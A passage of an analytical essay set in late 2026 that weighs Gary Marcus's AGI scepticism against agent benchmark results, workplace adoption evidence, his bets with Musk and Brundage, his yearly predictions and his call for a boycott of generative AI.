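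The two measures can be far apart. Claude Opus 5 had a partial score of 70.2% on the offline tasks, close to Astra's, but fully completed only 44.3% of tasks on the whole test. If we ignore the difference between the two sets of tasks, it earned just under half of the available credit on the tasks it didn't finish. According to *OSWorld2.0*, agents mostly fail because they forget constraints, miss information that arrives partway through, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work, rather than because they have trouble clicking or coding.

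In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a stricter test of software work than earlier ones. It grades changes to a program by whether its maintainers would accept them, so code that runs correctly can still fail, for instance because it duplicates something the program already does. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison.

### Work that a client would pay for

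The Remote Labor Index comes closest to an ordinary commercial test. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, such as animating an advertisement or redesigning a bathroom. The average project took about 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

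Human judges passed 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's projects, the highest rate in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That result dates from July, before Astra and Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5's rate was 6.3%. For the bathroom project, it delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to make was crude and misshapen. An AI judge the researchers tested passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as the human judges did. Companies that use AI to check AI's work could also accept work that human judges would reject.

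But the test demands more than matching any one person, because its projects come from 23 categories of freelance work. If the projects were spread evenly, someone who could do every project in two categories and none in the others would score about 9%. Fable 5, which scored 15.8%, may therefore still be more versatile than most freelancers. Its score is a much bigger problem for the claim that AI could replace freelancers as a group, since together they completed all 240 projects.

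Scores on these tests have risen quickly. The table gives the share of tasks that the best system completed in full:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 24.0% (June 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |
| AutomationBench | 9.9% (April 2026) | 41.4% (September 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% (original paper) | 44.3% (November 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

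The comparison for Agents' Last Exam is rough because its task set changed between the two dates. The first Remote Labor Index figure comes from Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the early agents had only an hour per project and little of the right software. Some of the later gain therefore probably came from better working conditions.

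Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks come with clear instructions, and that the agent doesn't have to question the client, respond to feedback or know a company's history. OpenAI's test, GDPval, covers tasks from 44 occupations, and by February 2026 judges had rated GPT-5.2 Pro's work as good as or better than the professionals' in 74% of comparisons. Yet the economic effects were still muted, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

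One of Epoch AI's researchers tried giving AI agents three tasks from the researcher's own job. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, which takes the researcher about two hours, including posting it on Epoch's website. OpenAI's browser agent copied the main text but made up the footnotes. The agents were early 2026 products, and Astra is much better at using a computer. But the researcher also argues that, whatever the model, when AI takes over one part of a job, the person spends more time on the parts that remain. If AI could write all the questions for a podcast, for example, somebody would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

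### Inside companies that use AI heavily

In October 2026 Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This is better evidence for Marcus than the NANDA report. Google DeepMind builds the models, employs people who know how to use them and has good reason to automate its own work, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to explain the 88%. But the figure doesn't show how much each person contributed, and a one-line instruction might count the same as a day of repairs.

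Another study from October 2026 found that coding agents raised the amount of code people produced but not the amount of finished software. This could happen even if the agents' code were good. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work on a program, and planning, reviewing and testing make up the other 60%. If an agent makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

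1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56

If the agent's code also makes the other work take 60% longer, perhaps because there is more code to review, that work grows from 0.6 to 0.96 and the gain disappears. The result is the same whether reviewers are fixing serious mistakes or have too much good code to read, so we can't tell which is happening by counting finished programs.

*TasteVal*, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, is evidence that AI can supply the judgment that people often assume must come from a person. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them while a separate coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently.

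Choosing a good experiment is skilled work, so Marcus can't fairly call the models mere typists. But the researchers had set the problems, and an experiment soon shows whether an idea worked. AI researchers also do more open-ended work, such as designing new tests, where METR's staff got nothing useful from the models.

### Slow adoption or missing ability

The usual reply to the economic argument is that new technology takes time to spread. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and took about another 20 years to reach half. Owners had to redesign their factories before the motors paid off. The low share in 1900 was not evidence that electric motors didn't work.

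Laws, costs and the need for someone to take responsibility can also keep a system from being used for work it can do. Similarly, a surgeon who moves to another country may not be allowed to operate until she gets a licence, even though she is as skilled as before.

But the comparison with electricity isn't entirely fair to Marcus. Factories had to reorganize to use electric motors because the motors couldn't adapt. A good new employee learns where the files are, asks whom to call and fits in with the odd habits of the office. If AI were that flexible, companies could use it with much less reorganization. The fact that they have to reorganize so much is some evidence that AI lacks this flexibility.

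Economic success wouldn't prove that artificial general intelligence has arrived. Tractors and other machines eliminated most farm jobs without being intelligent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but even if it's right, it shows only that AI is commercially useful.

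To separate missing ability from slow adoption, we'd need to look at cases where the two explanations predict different things:

| What we could observe | If ability is missing | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A company switches to a better model and changes nothing else | It soon needs much less human help | It needs about as much help as before |
| A company keeps the same model for a year | Finished work levels off early | Finished work keeps rising as staff reorganize |
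| Reviewers check the AI's work | They keep finding serious mistakes | They approve nearly all of it unchanged |
| A new company starts with no old procedures | It still has to hire people for most roles | It runs with very few people |
| A remote contractor gets the same files and permissions as the AI | The contractor finishes the job and the AI doesn't | Neither can finish until the company removes the obstacles |

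The comparison with a contractor is the most useful because a contractor would face the same obstacles as the AI. The Remote Labor Index comes close to this, since a freelancer had completed every project, and in July the best AI's work was good enough on fewer than one in six. Slow adoption can't explain that result. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the model affected the results about three times as much as changing the harness, which again suggests that ability was the main limit.

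These tests therefore support Marcus's view that current systems can't do most people's jobs, and they are much stronger evidence for it than the economic studies he and his colleagues cited. They will probably also go out of date faster, as the best score on AutomationBench quadrupled in five months. A stronger version of the contractor test would last several months and include changing instructions, difficult colleagues and mistakes that only become apparent later. An AI that did as well as the contractor under those conditions would refute the argument from jobs, even if hardly any companies used it yet.

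## Marcus's forecasts and bets on future AGI

At an event in December 2025, Marcus said that LLMs are "like a dress rehearsal" for AGI. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he meant that they let us think about what a world with AGI would be like, although they aren't AGI themselves. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a dress rehearsal usually comes just before the first performance and has the same cast, while Marcus expects a longer wait for AGI and probably a different technology.

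According to the summary of an interview on the podcast Keen On America, Marcus is confident that AGI will arrive by 2100, though not in 2027 and perhaps not even by 2050. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, a 2025 post, he wrote that he highly doubted it would come within three years but couldn't "absolutely promise" that it wouldn't come within ten. At the end of 2025 he ruled it out for 2026 and 2027.

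These statements are compatible, but he attaches no probabilities to them, so they would fit AGI arriving in either 2036 or 2090. AGI Friday's *Boom XOR Bust* calls it "pretty shocking" that the best-known sceptic now says only that AGI is at least a decade away.

His dates aren't unusual among forecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before Astra came out. In October the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*, but he didn't define AGI, so it will be hard to say whether he was right.

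Marcus's 2025 post also contains a calculation. He was criticizing *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes over AI research and eventually the world. Marcus supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, each with a 5% chance:

0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004

For simplicity he treated the eight as independent, and the result depends almost entirely on that assumption. If the first has a 5% chance but each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 0.05 × 0.8^7, or about 1%. Marcus is right that a detailed story is less likely than any single part of it. But AGI could arrive without the rest of the story, so the calculation is little help in predicting when it will.

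### The offer to Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet, and in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* he listed five things that he said AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
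3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries.
5. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three.

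The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, and within days other supporters had raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), the two men told Musk to accept the bet or admit that his forecasts were "off-the-cuff hunches". A week after the offer Musk still hadn't replied, and the bet never took place.

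Marcus may have been lucky. The forecasting site Metaculus asked its users whether AI would achieve at least three of the five tasks before 2030. An early snapshot in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows that they put the probability at 96%. They also gave AI a 99% chance of completing the novel task and a 90% chance for the proofs. Musk could have won without a robot that cooks, because the other four tasks need only a computer.

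### The bet with Brundage

Miles Brundage did accept a bet. He had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as senior adviser on preparing for AGI, and had left in October 2024. On 30 December, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed to these terms:

- Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise Marcus wins.
- Judges whom both men accept will decide. They have broad discretion and can take months.
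- A task counts if AI could do it at modest cost, which the two men put at about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. Nobody needs to have actually done it by then.
- Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but people may tailor a system to a task to some degree.
- Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage stakes $20,000, all of it for charity.

If p is Brundage's chance of winning, he breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

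2,000 × p = 20,000 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 20/22, or about 91%. In a footnote, both men promise to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner gets to choose where the money goes. This doesn't change the answer, because compared with giving $20,000 to a charity he likes, Brundage directs $2,000 more if he wins and $20,000 less if he loses.

The same odds favour Marcus as long as his chance of winning is above 9%, so somebody who is 15% sure of winning would accept them, as would somebody who is 99% sure. Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they say reflect Brundage's strong confidence. Brundage's other forecasts suggest the same confidence. He expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts on the forum LessWrong.

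In the Metaculus snapshot, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage should expect to lose about $16,000.

### The ten tasks so far

In September, when Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks as far as he knew. None of the best-known results since then fully meets the wording of a task either, but several come close:

| Task | Status in December 2026 |
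|---|---|
| 1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Never properly tested |
| 2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Partly shown |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Partly shown |
| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Partly shown, close to done |
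| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Partly shown |
| 6. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Partly shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Never properly tested |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Never properly tested |
| 9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Partly shown |
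| 10. Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Partly shown, close to done |

**Games.** Astra's 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games is the best result on any of the bet's ten tasks. It cost about $342 a game, far below the bet's allowance. The bet also permits tailoring, so OpenAI's adapter wouldn't disqualify the result. But those games wait for the player to move. The bet covers "almost any new video game", which would include racing games, where a model that took half a minute to think before steering would crash.

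**Proofs.** Marcus and Brundage made this task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now gets 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, whose proofs rely on results that are already in formal libraries or that can be found with a limited amount of extra reading. It has to get all 20 right. A system with a 95% chance on each paper would pass 36% of the time, and it would need nearly 97% on each to have a 50% chance of passing.

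AI systems have written computer-checked proofs of several famous theorems since September, so they can produce formal mathematics. But the task also requires them to follow somebody else's argument faithfully. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows the difficulty, since Lean accepted the code even though it didn't match the written version. Somebody could run the 20-paper test now, and we would learn more about this task from it than from a proof of another famous theorem.

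**Discoveries.** The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because Alpöge was heavily involved. Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem in December is a better candidate. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts and whether answering an old question shifts a paradigm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a similar doubt. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that an AGI should be able to come up with "a new Riemann hypothesis", not just prove existing conjectures.

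**Code.** In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. It still had bugs and used an existing compiler for part of the job.

Few human teams could reliably write a 10,000-line program with no bugs at all. If programmers leave one bug per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, about one such program in 22,000 will be bug-free. So the judges will probably have to ask whether the program has any bugs that matter to its user.

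The legal tools that invented or misdescribed cases in up to a third of their answers are now old. Software can also look up every case a brief cites, so ten person-weeks should be enough to catch the invented ones. It's harder to check that a real case supports the argument and that the brief would persuade a judge.

Under a clarification, the obituaries must now match those in *The New York Times* in length and quality. In 2024 the research organization FutureHouse found that its AI system wrote articles about human genes with fewer unsupported statements than Wikipedia's. That's encouraging, but an obituary writer also has to make a life interesting and avoid confusing two people with the same name.

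**Novels and films.** *2025 in AI predictions* concluded that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025. In 2024 Marzena Karpinska and colleagues asked people who had read recent novels to write pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both statements correctly in 56% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Current models are much stronger, so the study is mainly useful as a design for a new test.

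Films are harder to assess. In 2024 Google showed its model Gemini 1.5 Pro answering questions about a 44-minute Buster Keaton comedy, but people have been writing about that film for a century. A fair test would use a film on its opening day, before anyone had reviewed it. Vision was still the most common source of errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a model that understands novels may not understand films.

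**Books and screenplays.** Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues found in 2025 that readers with professional training in writing preferred an AI's passages to those by human experts once the AI had been trained on a particular author's books. The passages were at most a few hundred words long. A good page is some evidence that an AI can imitate a style, but it doesn't show that the AI can plan a book, and readers haven't compared whole books this way.

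Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks, so it must succeed at one or more of the three involving books, screenplays and discoveries. Even if AI were certain to succeed at the other seven, it would need about a 55% chance on each of these three, assuming independent outcomes, to give Brundage the 91% chance of winning at which he breaks even. AI may well succeed at most of the ten tasks and Brundage still lose. However, the judges have to consider what AI could do with $1 million and ten person-weeks, which Marcus's remark that no AI has succeeded at a task yet doesn't settle.

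### Tasks that most people would fail

A reader commenting on the bet objected that the books, screenplays and discoveries verge on superintelligence, and told Marcus, "You probably got a good deal there." The objection is correct if we treat the list as a definition of AGI, since probably nobody alive could do eight of the tasks. Marcus and Brundage themselves say we might expect only four from ordinary adults, and three seems more accurate after the clarification about obituaries.

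But the two men claim only that success at eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. If Brundage wins, the case for AGI will be very strong. If AI does only seven, Marcus wins, but that AI could still meet the definition he signed in 2025, which is based on a well-educated adult. He therefore can't use the bet to show that AGI hasn't arrived, and this is the fair part of Forrester's complaint about goalposts.

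### Predictions with dates

Marcus has also published predictions for each of the last two years. Marcus, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, sorted his by confidence, with 17 high, six medium and two low. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. These are some of the more informative predictions from both years:

| Prediction | Year | Result |
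|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 2025 | Hit, by most definitions |
| No single system solves more than four of the bet's tasks | 2025 | Hit |
| AI agents get endless hype but are far from reliable | 2025 | Hit |
| Valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall | 2025 | Miss |
| Generative AI may play an important part in a large cyberattack (low confidence) | 2025 | Hit |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | 2026 | Disputed, and still open for 2027 |
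| Home robots are "all demo and very little product" | 2026 | Too vague to score without a number |
| People remember 2025 as the year of the peak bubble | 2026 | Miss |
| The backlash against generative AI grows | 2026 | Hit |
| Trump may distance himself from AI | 2026 | Miss so far |

In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a cyberattack against about 30 organizations.

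Marcus did better than many of the people he criticizes. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false, and Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 as false. In 2022, Marcus "absolutely" guaranteed that Tesla wouldn't ship fully self-driving cars that year or the next, and he was right.

Marcus's record of 16 correct predictions out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 17 were safe. He predicted, for example, that copyright lawsuits would continue and power consumption would rise. Predicting each year that AGI won't arrive is also safe. The prediction will be right every year until AGI arrives, so it is little help in telling which year that will be.

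Over a longer period, the sceptics' record looks worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Experienced forecasters and the general public had expected too little progress, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Developments that company heads predicted in six months typically took six to 18. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was wrong about the year, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof only about eight months after it ended.

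Marcus's clearest mistake was about valuations. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, near what he called the peak of the bubble. A year later they were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, he admitted that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He had similarly admitted that in 2024 he was "flat out wrong about investors".

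By then prices were falling. Marcus reported that Nvidia's shares had lost 29% in six months and those of the cloud company CoreWeave 54%, and he thought the bubble was finally popping. Raw Story's *This 'utter failure' from Trump could 'stun the world' in 2026* reports that he had suggested a burst bubble as a possible surprise of 2026, so he was closer that time. He also warned that Anthropic's stock market debut might be in jeopardy, but it went ahead six days later. None of this has much to do with AGI, because a technology can work even when its investors lose money, as railways did in the 1840s.

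Trump hasn't distanced himself from AI. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reports that in late September Trump met technology executives and said the country must not lose its lead over China. According to Mowshowitz, when the market fell in November after Huang lost his job at Nvidia, Trump intervened to have him reinstated.

Marcus also predicted that his predictions for 2026 would be less accurate than those for the year before, and that seems to be coming true.

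### Unlikely extinction and a boycott

On 9 September 2026, six days after saying that Astra wasn't proof of AGI, Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the machines are dangerous because they are too unreliable to trust and we are quickly giving them too much power, not because they are too smart. His call for a boycott is therefore consistent with his view that the technology falls short of its makers' claims.

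Marcus distinguishes human extinction from other catastrophes. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he writes, where p(doom) is the probability that AI destroys humanity. He worries about pathogens designed with AI, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. In 2025 he had written in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* that his estimate had gone up, partly because Musk had become so reckless, though it could still be low after a large increase.

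Others put the risk much higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and that Amodei sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure covers more than extinction, so it may be close to what Marcus calls dystopia.

Marcus's fear that AI could help somebody make a pathogen is in some tension with his complaint that it is unreliable, but a terrorist, like a mathematician with a proof checker, can try many times and needs only one success. A model that succeeds one time in 50 might therefore be very useful to the terrorist, even though it would be useless for managing a hospital's records.

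His reason for doubting extinction is weaker. He says people are too widely spread, too genetically diverse and too resilient for machines to kill everyone, and that we would fight back. Being spread out and genetically diverse protects us well against a single plague, but it would help less against an intelligent opponent that could plan a second attack on the survivors. Marcus accepts that superintelligence is possible, so he would need to explain why it couldn't do that.

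The boycott is conditional. Marcus wants companies to stop building AI that we can't trust, or at least stop releasing it and giving it access to the internet, until they can make it follow instructions consistently. He doesn't want a permanent ban on AI or on superintelligence. He also wants the United States to make a deal with China. He suggests that one remedy might be a return to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input and which he says "does not get us into trouble".

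That is too generous to deterministic software. In 2012 a faulty trading program lost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes by following its instructions exactly. A deterministic program makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easier to find and fix, but it can still do harm first.

Critics often say that sceptics like Marcus make people complacent. A government that believes AGI is at least ten years away may spend three years drafting a law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, but also that they might not. If he is right that this could happen, preparing for AGI to arrive in the 2030s would be a serious mistake. Todd's finding that most people underestimated recent progress makes this worry harder to dismiss.

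The charge doesn't fit Marcus's own advice very well. He said in 2025 that we weren't prepared for AGI and wouldn't be in ten years either unless we started preparing. He told PBS that self-regulation wasn't enough, and a boycott is more drastic than what most believers in imminent AGI have asked for. His readers could still remember only the reassuring half of his message, especially when he tells them not to worry too much about extinction.

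Marcus makes the opposite accusation in his post on *AI 2027*. He argues that frightening stories about superintelligence are free advertising for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they convince investors and governments that they have to win the race. That may sometimes happen, but his own call for a boycott began with such a warning. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had just written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus thinks that estimate is too high, but he quoted it as the reason to act.
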